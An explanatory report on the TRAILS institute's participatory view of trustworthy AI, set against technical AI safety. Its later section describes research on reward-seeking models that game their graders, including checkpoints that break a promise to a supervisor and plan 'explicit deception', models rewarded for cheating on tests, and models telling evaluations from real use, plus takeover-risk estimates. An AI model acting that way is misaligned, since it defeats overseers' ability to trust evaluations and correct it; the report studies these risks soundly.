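# TRAILS on trustworthy AI: public participation compared with technical AI safety

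## What TRAILS is and what its two funders want from it

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is a US research institute in which four universities study what it would take for artificial intelligence to deserve public trust. Two federal agencies fund it: the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's leaders hold that AI will deserve trust only if the people it affects have a say in its design, deployment and governance. Many AI safety researchers start instead with the technical problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended.

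NSF announced TRAILS on 4 May 2023 with an award of $20 million. It was one of seven new AI institutes, which together received $140 million, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Maryland leads the institute, with George Washington University (GW) and Morgan State University as partners. Cornell University began in a supporting role and is now the fourth member.

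Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist at Maryland, directs TRAILS. David Broniatowski, who teaches engineering management and systems engineering at GW, headed GW's side at the launch and is now deputy director. He also leads the work on how people make sense of AI systems. Katie Shilton, a Maryland specialist in ethics and sociotechnical systems (technology considered together with the people and organisations around it), took charge of participatory design. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, took on machine-learning methods, and Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at GW, took on governance. Virginia Byrne, a higher education scholar at Morgan State, leads community projects on AI in education.

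*Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, gives the award's term as 1 June 2023 to an estimated 31 May 2028. NSF commits the money in stages. The total rose from $2.25 million to $17.19 million by September 2025, when HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, an entry in a commercial database of federal spending, listed the award as ongoing. In August 2026, TRAILS announced a fourth round of its own small grants, totaling just over $515,000 for five research teams.

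### Trust, trustworthiness and the two research communities

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something when doing so puts them at risk. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system, with the people and rules around it, deserves that reliance. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. At the launch, Daumé spoke of people who "overtrust" AI, expecting it to do things it fundamentally cannot do, and of people who "undertrust" it and so pass up systems that would have helped them. A campaign that only raised public confidence in AI would make overtrust worse. The institute's stated goal is for people to trust a system as much as it deserves.

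Daumé also gave a simpler definition when he opened the institute's 2026 conference. He said he had asked a five-year-old what "trusted" means and been told "is there to help me" (GW Today, *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future*, 2026). He took this to mean that a trustworthy system is there to benefit the people who use it or are affected by it. An engineer would more likely start with whether the system works, since a system meant to help people can still fail to work.

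Participation means involving the people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, in its design, evaluation, deployment and governance. Answering a user survey can count as participation, but it involves people much less than having a seat on the body that decides whether to buy the system.

Two research communities have formed around the harms of AI. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, rights, accountability and the social harms AI causes now, such as when a hiring tool marks down applicants from one group. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not, with special concern for severe harm from capable systems. TRAILS uses vocabulary closer to that of AI ethics, but in its award summary it also promises tools to make AI systems more robust, which is ordinary safety research.

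### One call for proposals, two agencies

The funders set out what they wanted before TRAILS existed, in the National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021; NSF 22-502). TRAILS won its funding under this call. NSF invited proposals on six themes and planned to make about one award for the fifth, "Trustworthy AI", which NIST helped fund. Awards were to range from $16 million to $20 million, and TRAILS received the maximum.

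NSF required Theme 5 applicants to address three questions together: what makes an AI system trustworthy, how to build such systems, and how to account for the ethical and social values of the people affected. On the first question, NSF compared AI with cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are reliable and predictable, have to meet measurable standards, and come with access to help when they break. As AI grows more complex, and especially as researchers pursue general AI, NSF expected the requirements for trusting it to become more like those for trusting other people. People would want to know that a system acts in their interest, obeys the law and respects their values.

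NSF held that trustworthy AI systems need more than reliability and dependability. It also wanted them to be transparent, accountable and explainable, and able to recognise when they lack the expertise to succeed. The factors it called necessary included the development team's expertise and "broad and equitable stakeholder involvement", where a stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a system. NSF thus made participation a condition of trustworthy AI two years before TRAILS opened. The institute's leaders did not have to persuade NSF that trustworthy AI requires participation, and NSF's agreement is not independent evidence that it does.

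NSF was paying for foundational AI research, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on one application, as well as public outreach. Every institute in the programme had to advance this research, and NSF warned that a proposal without a clear plan for ambitious advances was unlikely to qualify.

The passage on NIST is more practical. The institute was to play a major part in developing "meaningful measures, benchmarks, testbeds, and certification methods". A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, a testbed is a controlled setting for trying them out, and certification is a formal finding that a system meets a requirement. NIST also hoped the institute would be a research partner on good practice in building, buying, deploying and evaluating AI, and would help set challenge problems and assemble data for them.

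Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, made the same point at the launch. She said in a statement (NIST, 2023) that the current ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, and their effects on individuals, communities and society, was "limited". She hoped TRAILS would improve understanding of the foundations of trustworthy AI and of how to build systems that are actually trusted by the people who use them or are affected by them. Both remarks closely follow the wording of the 2021 call.

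NIST had by then given its own account of what trustworthiness consists of. In its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that it published in January 2023, the agency set out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

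The others depend on the first of these. Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist, argued in *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Northwestern University centre CASMI, that a system can be safe, secure and interpretable and still not be trustworthy if it lacks validity and reliability. A system is valid when it does what its makers say it does. A fraud detection tool that actually picks out people who recently moved house is invalid, however secure and interpretable it is.

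Public involvement is not among the seven, so one can read the two agencies as wanting somewhat different things, with NSF seeking new science and a broader process and NIST seeking instruments. Workshops with tenants or patients could satisfy the demand for stakeholder involvement without producing a measure that a standards body could use. A benchmark could be very useful to NIST even if nobody outside a laboratory helped choose what it measures.

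This is a difference of emphasis, inferred from the documents, and should not be overstated. The call joins both demands in a single theme, and NSF required sound measurement in all three parts of the research. NIST also showed some interest in participation. Its invitation to outside organisations to help it measure AI, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), refers to safeguards "informed by community stakeholders across various levels of our society". Both agencies also wanted to promote the adoption of AI, a motive that is easy to overlook beside the language of rights. Theme 5 opens with the argument that more trustworthy AI will speed up acceptance and adoption, and the award summary includes the warning that untrustworthy systems will spread more slowly.

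### How both agencies moved in 2025 and 2026

The change in NIST's priorities is clearest in the consortium it set up with that 2023 notice. The consortium brought together companies, universities and other organisations to work on measuring AI. NIST asked members for expertise in at least one of seventeen areas, including AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and socio-technical methods.

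In March 2025, after new executive orders from President Donald Trump, NIST revised the consortium's research plan. Daumé (2025) compared the two versions and posted the result on Bluesky on 4 March. By his account, the new plan no longer included safety, responsibility, fairness or sociotechnical work. It also omitted content authentication, the radiological and nuclear parts of weapons risk, and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help. The cuts affected both research communities, since fairness and sociotechnical methods belong to AI ethics and autonomous replication is a standard concern of technical AI safety.

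The change went beyond one document. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that NIST's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, the renamed centre puts more weight on national security and American competitiveness. The administration's 2025 AI plan also instructs NIST to remove the Risk Management Framework's references to misinformation, to climate change, and to diversity, equity and inclusion, as Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes.

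On 29 May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and redirected it towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Some work on risk continues. One of the six new task groups is to build tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, another deals with misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models, and NIST restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security. NIST expects much of the previous work to continue, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

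It is hard to tell how much work the consortium had done before. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In 2023 NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". Under the amended agreement of 2026, members may describe their part in the consortium publicly only in set wording, and they must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance. This way of writing measures of trustworthiness is far from participation as TRAILS understands it.

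By October 2026 NIST had rewritten the list of expertise again, and its invitation to new members now uses "super intelligence" where the 2023 notice used "AI". The list no longer includes "trustworthy AI", the phrase in TRAILS's own name, or six more of the original seventeen areas: safety, responsible AI, fairness, socio-technical methods, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and the study of people and AI working together. NIST added security vulnerabilities. It kept measurement, governance, evaluation, explainability and psychometrics (the science of measuring mental traits and attitudes), and TRAILS can still offer NIST a good deal in those areas because it measures how people perceive and interpret AI.

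At NSF, the change concerned who may benefit from research programmes. NSF uses "broadening participation" to mean bringing more people, and more kinds of people, into science. In the 2021 call, it told institutes to focus on "the full range of groups currently under-represented in science and engineering". In April 2025 it announced that such efforts must create opportunities for all Americans and should not favour some groups at the expense of others. On 19 April Daumé wrote on Bluesky that the rule seemed to him to allow programmes for groups without legal protection but forbid them for groups that have it, and asked whether he had understood it correctly. That is a critic's reading, but it shows the difficulty for an institute like his. He wrote the same day that NSF had terminated one of his grants, which was for software to help moderators of online forums. That grant was separate from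 the TRAILS award, which continued.

By participation, NSF means recruiting people into fields such as computer science, while the institute means involving the public in decisions about AI, for example by asking a neighbourhood what it thinks of a policing algorithm. TRAILS set out to do both. The University of Maryland College of Information describes a special focus on teaching "historically marginalized and minoritized groups" and on recruiting and keeping people from those communities. The new rule most directly affects that teaching and recruitment, and leaves more room for research on public involvement.

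### The mission in 2023 and in 2026

At its launch, TRAILS undertook to transform AI from a practice driven mainly by technological innovation into one that answers to ethics, human rights and the views of "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". The wording varied even that week. Maryland's announcement and George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023) both referred to "input and feedback from" those communities, but GW described the institute as "encouraging innovations" that put such concerns in the foreground. NIST's online notice, last updated in February 2025, instead refers to "support for" the communities. Only input is participation, because it comes from the communities rather than going to them.

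A different version appeared in July 2025 in UMIACS's *TRAILS Announces Third Round of Seed Funding* (2025). UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute that helps to administer TRAILS, describes AI moving towards a practice that encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. The sentence does not mention marginalised communities or ethics.

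In early 2026 the institute's site still carried the older wording of the 2023 mission in full, and TRAILS still listed "centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" as part of its strategy. In March, GW's report of the annual conference described the mission as ethics, human rights and input from "communities", without specifying which ones, and summarized it as a move from "tech first" to "people first". These versions overlap in time and come from different offices, so they do not show that the policy changed on a particular date. In August 2026 TRAILS wrote of AI that is trustworthy, accountable and aligned with society's needs as well as technically advanced. One of the five projects it funded that month, which Shilton helps to run, examines how local governments in Maryland and Washington involve the public in their decisions about AI.

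## The case for participation as the way to trustworthy AI

No known TRAILS document sets out a theory of change, meaning an account of how an organisation expects its activities to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The institute's leaders have made their case piecemeal in announcements, papers and interviews. The boldest version is on a web page, George Washington University's *Trustworthy AI*, where TRAILS researchers hold that AI can have neither trust nor accountability unless a diverse range of stakeholders takes part. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

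1. A small number of people build AI systems, out of public view. This is an empirical claim.
2. The people those systems affect have no say in them. This is empirical too, though the view that they ought to have a say is a moral one.
3. Builders therefore miss needs and values that they never learned about. This is empirical, but deciding whose values should count is a moral matter.
4. People end up trusting some systems more than they deserve and others less. This is empirical, once there is an agreed standard for what deserves trust.
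5. If people take part at every stage, and if laws and institutions hold builders to account, trust comes to match trustworthiness. This is an empirical prediction, and the whole programme rests on it.

A separate, purely moral argument is that people are entitled to a say in systems that shape their lives, even if their involvement would not make the systems better. Evidence about results could refute the prediction that participation improves AI systems without weakening this argument.

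### Few builders and little say

On its website, TRAILS describes AI development as an "opaque and insular process" that the public cannot see or understand, and so is unlikely to trust. Daumé gave OpenAI as an example in Roadmap's interview *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, from around the start of 2024, describing it as a couple of hundred demographically similar people whose decisions affect a great many others. OpenAI has long since outgrown that head count, but a bigger company can be just as closed.

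The most systematic evidence on public involvement concerns government policy, not product design. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined 68 countries and the European Union, 43 of which had a national AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 had tried to involve citizens in writing it, 13 had invited anyone to comment, and four could show that the comments had helped shape the text.

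Later consultations went little better. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Colombia's science ministry took comments for just over a week. It published a final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That judgment is harsh on Australia, whose government published a reply linking comments to specific measures, including a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. Neither study looked inside companies, where developers make most of the decisions about how a system behaves.

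### What builders miss, and whether there is time to ask

In Roadmap, Daumé argues that AI systems have to follow social norms that their users never state. His example is someone who asks an image generator for a wintry scene with a fireplace and leaves the system to fill in everything else. Most people would not mind if the system added a cat, but they might well mind a naked person, even though nobody thinks to rule one out in the request. Daumé connects this with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or society intend, and finds it worrying that companies settle these norms without broad input.

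Evaluations of AI output can go wrong for the same reason. Michael Madaio, a Google research scientist who spoke at the institute's 2026 conference, described AI-generated images of cultures outside the Global North. GW Today reported that evaluators may rate an image as accurate because it shows a landmark from the right country, and fail to notice cultural details that do not belong together. Madaio and his colleagues held community workshops in three South Asian countries to design better tests, and developed five new metrics from them.

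Broniatowski reaches a similar conclusion from systems engineering, the discipline of designing large, complicated systems as a whole. In *David Broniatowski and Pamela Isom*, a January 2025 episode of the podcast AI or Not, he described a standard early stage called requirements elicitation. Engineers identify their customers and anyone else the system will affect, talk to them, and find out what they need. A team that does this badly delivers something nobody uses and has to start again. On big government projects, that means late delivery, overspending and lost contracts.

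Isom, the podcast's host, told Broniatowski that everybody says they want diverse perspectives, "but you don't have time to get all that". He answered that speed always trades off against accuracy, and that listening early saves effort later. He conceded that AI developers might become "a little bit less experimental" as a result, and said society would have to work out what balance it was comfortable with.

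This is a good answer for a contractor whose one large client can refuse a system that does not meet its needs. It works less well for commercial AI. A company can release a product, wait for complaints and patch it, while much of the harm from its mistakes falls on people who are not its customers, such as applicants whom a bank turns away using the software. Listening to people early may not save the company money, so it would need another reason to do it, such as a legal duty. It is also hard to say whom the makers of a general-purpose chatbot should consult, since almost anyone might use it for almost anything. Broniatowski offered no figures from AI projects on what consultation costs or saves.

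He did say that if people take part and nobody listens to them, that is "not participation at all". By that minimum standard, most of the consultations Aaronson studied would not count as participation.

### Helping people or replacing them

Daumé's interest in asking people what they need is tied to his preference for augmentation, which means building AI systems that help people do their own work or do things they could not do before. Much of the field aims instead at automation, in which a machine takes over a person's task. He told Roadmap that if he could change one thing, he would get people to stop worrying about autonomous AI and think more about systems that help people.

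Daumé gave a technical reason why helping people is harder than replacing them in AI or Not's *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, a session recorded live at a TRAILS conference in early 2025. Developers generally have the data to replace someone, because they can record what that person produces and train a system to reproduce it. To help the same person, they need to understand how she works and uses her tools. Her finished output does not reveal that, so somebody has to watch her or ask her. In the earlier interview, Daumé pointed out that a self-driving lorry can drive, but that a lorry driver's job also includes repairing the lorry, which a developer who set out to help drivers would need to know.

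So augmentation requires participation in a way that automation does not. But the preference for augmentation is also partly moral. Daumé said that a 20% gain in employee efficiency is fine for an owner who wants to maximise profits, but that this is not his own goal. Herd and Chornobroff's *TRAILS Researchers Discuss How AI Will Change the Way We Live* summarises an interview in which Shilton similarly wants people to ask what AI tools are good for ethically, not only instrumentally.

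However, people other than workers also have a stake. A patient might do better with a fully automatic diagnosis than with a tool designed around the doctor. Consulting both patient and doctor would reveal this conflict but not settle it.

### Trust as accepting vulnerability

Daumé told Roadmap that trusting something means making oneself vulnerable to it, and that trust is needed only when something can go wrong. A driver following Google Maps trusts it not to send the car into a river.

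Daumé's fullest example is an 18-wheel lorry overtaking him on the motorway. He trusts it not to change lanes and hit him, though he knows nothing about the driver. He does know that drivers need a licence, that the lorry has a phone number on the back to call if something goes wrong, that there is insurance, and that regulations govern how manufacturers build lorries. Society developed these safeguards gradually, and there was a time before traffic lights, licences and seat belts. Daumé concludes that trust depends on the person, the technology and a "social infrastructure" that ensures accountability. He thinks AI needs its own infrastructure, though it will be harder for that infrastructure to keep up.

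The example supports accountability much better than it supports participation. Few motorists have had any say in how lorries work or who may drive them, beyond voting for a legislature, but they trust lorries anyway. Most users of Google Maps had no say in how it works either. In the same interview, Daumé says that people are "very unlikely to trust things that they have no say in", but his own warning about overtrust is evidence against this. The University of Maryland reported his concern that people and organisations who overtrust AI can give up their own power to systems that are not acting in their interest. Presumably most of those people had no say in the systems either. Participation is therefore not necessary for trust, but it might still be needed for trust to be deserved, because it could improve the systems and teach people what the systems can and cannot do.

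Some of the information that would help people judge a system is technical. Daumé asks whether it can signal uncertainty to its user, and whether it can be shown not to behave erratically. But in March 2026 he defined something trusted as something that "is there to help me", which covers purpose as well as performance. Debt-collection software could be accurate and predictable and still not be there to help the debtor, though it may well be there to help the lender. Daumé applies his definition to both the people who use a system and the people it affects, but gives no rule for cases where their interests conflict.

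Shilton claims less for participation than her colleagues do. "Ultimately, we can't control whether people trust AI or not," she says in UMIACS's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026). Developers can control whether their systems are trustworthy, and she thinks participation is really important for that. According to the abstract of her Humanities Institute talk, *Trust, Trustworthiness and Participation* (2025), participation is promising because it brings a wider range of expertise to decisions about AI, but it is not necessarily a straightforward way to build public trust.

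Magana Arango and Shilton give the reasoning behind this in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a review of 95 participatory projects. They separate what participation does for participants from what it does for the system. For example, when members of a community help choose the data for training a model, they learn what the data includes and leaves out, so they can better judge when to rely on the result. The developers learn which data suits the setting, and that can make the system more worthy of trust. However, only the participants get this education, and their better-informed trust may reach the wider public only indirectly. Magana Arango and Shilton therefore consider participation on its own an expensive way to build trust. They also call its relationship to trustworthiness "complex and unproven", which is a much weaker claim than that there can be no trust without participation.

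### The refused loan

Broniatowski thinks discussion of AI tends to stay at two levels, the algorithm and its effects on society, and to skip the individual who has to make sense of what the algorithm has done. He uses "interpretability" for what an output means to a person, given that person's goals and values. "Explainability" is his word for how the system works. (Safety researchers usually use "interpretability" for understanding a model's internal workings, which is closer to his explainability.)

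Broniatowski gives the example of an automatic system that rejects a loan application. A technical explanation might list the factors behind the decision and their weights. The applicant instead wants to know whether she needs a different job, whether this is discrimination, and whether the designers left out something important about her and she can do anything about it. Broniatowski compares this with his car. He doesn't really know how it works, but he knows that it gets him to his job on time and that he could lose the job if it breaks down.

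Two people may also read the same refusal differently, one as discrimination and the other as a fair decision based on a score that needs improving. He thinks these readings follow from people's values and what they already know, so psychologists can study them and designers can use the findings to help people see whether a decision fits their values. He considers this fit one of the biggest predictors of trust.

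He goes too far in saying that a computer scientist can address none of the applicant's questions. Tests across thousands of applications could help show whether the system discriminates, and without that evidence the applicant can rely only on her impression. A lender with a biased system could satisfy her with a reassuring letter.

Broniatowski makes a separate argument about consent. He accepts that AI is improving many people's lives, but objects that they never agreed to it. Some people would reject a system that helps them by an objective measure because it conflicts with who they are or how they want to live, so a study showing that the system had raised incomes would not answer his objection. He wants to respect people's choices by letting them opt in or out.

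The right to opt out is easy to grant for a phone app. It does little for a borrower if every lender uses similar software, and a resident cannot individually opt out of an algorithm that directs police patrols to her street. A community would have to make such choices together, and some members would then live under a system they had voted against, so participation would have given them a hearing without securing their consent.

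### The four research thrusts

*Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI's Trustworthiness* (Castillo, 2023) reports that the universities chose participation as the unifying theme of their joint proposal after NSF had turned down an earlier one from Maryland. The institute's four research thrusts divide up the work of putting participation into practice.

In Shilton's thrust, participatory design, researchers find out what people need and value. Goldstein's thrust, methods and metrics, is meant to turn those values into algorithms and measures. In the sense-making thrust, Broniatowski uses psychological measurement and experiments to find out whether a system's reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability lead people to an appropriate level of trust. Aaronson's thrust, participatory governance, deals with the sort of infrastructure that surrounds Daumé's lorry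 and with how policymakers can give developers a reason to involve the public.

The difficult part is getting from one thrust to the next, because somebody has to convert what people say in a workshop into something a computer can optimise. Magana Arango and Shilton describe how one project, WeBuildAI, did this with a charity that transports donated food. Stakeholders gave scores that set how much weight the algorithm put on each feature, such as a consideration of fairness or efficiency. Later they looked at visualisations of the resulting models and chose the one that best expressed their beliefs. A large language model has no such list of features to score, and the review found a gap in participatory work on how people interact with these models.

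There was also a gap in sense-making. When TRAILS opened, Broniatowski said in Technical.ly's *With NSF support, a group of tech and policy experts teamed up* that developers had measures meant to promote transparency and trust, but that there was little evaluation of whether they worked. He planned to bring in users to find out. Such studies are participation only in a limited sense, because the users supply data and the researchers decide what to do with it.

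### Deserving trust or winning acceptance

Besides aiming to match trust to trustworthiness, TRAILS says on its website that it expects its research to "increase trust in AI" over time. It calls trust "the glue" that will let AI systems meet their potential. Aaronson and Zable similarly argue that society is unlikely to accept AI unless the public has a voice in it. But increasing trust would be a mistake wherever people already overtrust a system, and if acceptance is the aim, friendly consultations might achieve it without improving anything. Critics use the term "participation washing" for cases where a company makes a show of including people.

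The award summary on the University of Maryland College of Information site warns of slower adoption and attributes it to AI's lack of trustworthiness, for which the remedy is better AI. The summary also names helping communities make informed choices about adopting AI as a first goal, and an informed choice can be a refusal. The current list of goals in TRAILS's *Research* includes reducing barriers to adoption, but this refers to adopting tools for making AI trustworthy.

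Broniatowski's comparisons with other technologies show how easily the two aims are confused. Vaccines arrived in record time during the pandemic and made it less severe, he said on AI or Not, yet some people refused them because they felt that others were telling them what to do, a backlash psychologists call reactance. Nuclear power could bring major benefits, in his view, but Americans distrust it because of several near-failures and doubts about who pays for it and how operators will deal with the waste. He does not want people to oppose AI that could help them merely because they distrust its developers.

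With both vaccines and AI, Broniatowski starts with a technology he believes to be beneficial and counts the public's refusal as a loss. For vaccines he has good grounds, since clinical trials had measured the benefit before governments offered them to the public. AI is many different systems, and refusing the ones that do not work is no loss. Broniatowski allows for this, saying that distrust of AI "may be warranted" and that the way to find out is to hear people's concerns, investigate them and fix whatever is wrong.

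Ventsias (2026) describes a project, funded in August, in which Broniatowski and the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna will use reports from the AI Incident Database to study why people react differently to the same AI success or failure. They will also test whether explanations tailored to people's worldviews rebuild public trust better than technical detail does. Such an explanation would serve the institute's goal if it restored trust in a system that its developers had repaired, but it would produce overtrust if it worked just as well for a system they had left broken. Measuring trust alone would not distinguish the two cases.

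## The technical AI safety view and how TRAILS leaders respond to it

Many technical safety researchers think measuring how a system behaves has a similar weakness. An AI system can do well on every test for a reason that no longer applies after testing, and until then neither its users nor its developers would notice anything wrong. The researchers' argument starts from how developers train these systems.

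### Wanting one thing and rewarding another

Much of the training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model that predicts what people would like, or a program that runs tests on code. The grader rarely measures exactly what the developers want. For instance, they want working software, but the grader rewards software that passes its tests. Software that passes usually works, but when it doesn't, training still makes the model more likely to produce software like it.

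*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives two simple examples. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a game learned to run to the right instead. A system for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

A more capable model can learn a more general shortcut, because it may be able to work out that it is being graded and what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They expect further training to reinforce reward-seeking, because doing what the grader rewards earns a high score in almost any training environment.

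Reward-seeking is also hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, so training cannot penalise it. Safety tests may not reveal it either, because they have graders too. The difference would show when nobody was checking, or when the people in charge could no longer judge the model's work or correct the model.

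### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues gave models false information about the grader and checked whether they acted on it. Because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test, they trained the models further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers written as if the false information were true.

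Their early attempts failed. When the documents described only the grader's taste in code, models inferred that other people shared it, so a change in style could have been an attempt to serve users. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is:

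R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers first convert each rate p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move closer to that limit. On this scale a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds.

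Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but it also lets them avoid faulting their method.

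The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions from successive stages of training) of OpenAI's o3, all from one capability-focused run with no safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever authority it conflicted with. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to any authority in the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

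Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completion no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

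| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. When it learned that honesty would score well, it became honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that leadership treats broken commitments as a failure, reasons that the tests will fail if it is honest, describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out. A second scenario, about falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

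Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, that had been rewarded in training for cheating on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The checkpoints lacked safety training, so these results do not describe o3 as the public used it. They come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have altered the models in ways that nobody checked. The researchers also needed many adjustments before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, that result would be hard to interpret. But reward-seeking grew during training meant to improve the model's abilities, even though OpenAI had not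 set out to produce it.

### From gaming a score to losing control

A model that games a coding test wastes a programmer's afternoon, but proponents of the technical safety view argue that the same tendency could be catastrophic in a system able to plan, deceive and hack better than the people overseeing it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared such oversight to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

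Hinton was speaking in Toronto in November 2026, at the lecture series named after him. The main lecturer was Paul Christiano, who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board. He told the audience that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as humans do now. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

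Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems themselves will find a solution.

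These figures are one expert's judgment, though few people know more about how laboratories train models. Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency to side with a grader in coding tasks. To take over, a system would also need goals that reach well beyond its task and the ability to defeat everyone trying to stop it. No experiment yields the 10% figure, and there are no past takeovers to check it against.

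A broader group of experts describes weaknesses in current safeguards in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report had more than 100 contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. In a commentary with the same title, Fattahi (2026) highlights the report's warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The report also found that models had learned to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, which makes the evaluations less reliable.

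The report, published in February, is already out of date on AI capabilities. According to a passage quoted in the law blog post *AI Safety* (2026), AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### What Daumé said, and when

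Daumé made his best-known remarks on these dangers in 2023 and early 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. The remarks are his own opinions, and TRAILS has no known position on existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently end people's control over their future.

In June 2023, Hal Daumé III named election interference and hacking as the misuses of AI most in need of attention (University of Maryland, *Hal Daumé III Navigates the Risks and Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*). He was also concerned that AI would let less skilled people run spear phishing campaigns, which use messages tailored to deceive a particular victim.

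That September he told Carroll (2023), in *Building AI You Can Trust*, that he was "definitely not in the doom-and-gloom crowd". He said that something could go terribly wrong, but that many things are remotely possible and not worth much worry. He expected unintended consequences in everyday settings, for example from recommender systems, which choose the next song, video or post. He had read that Instagram's algorithm gave higher ratings to photos of people in revealing clothes, and that people had begun to dress accordingly. He also mentioned a much worse case, in which such systems had promoted genocide.

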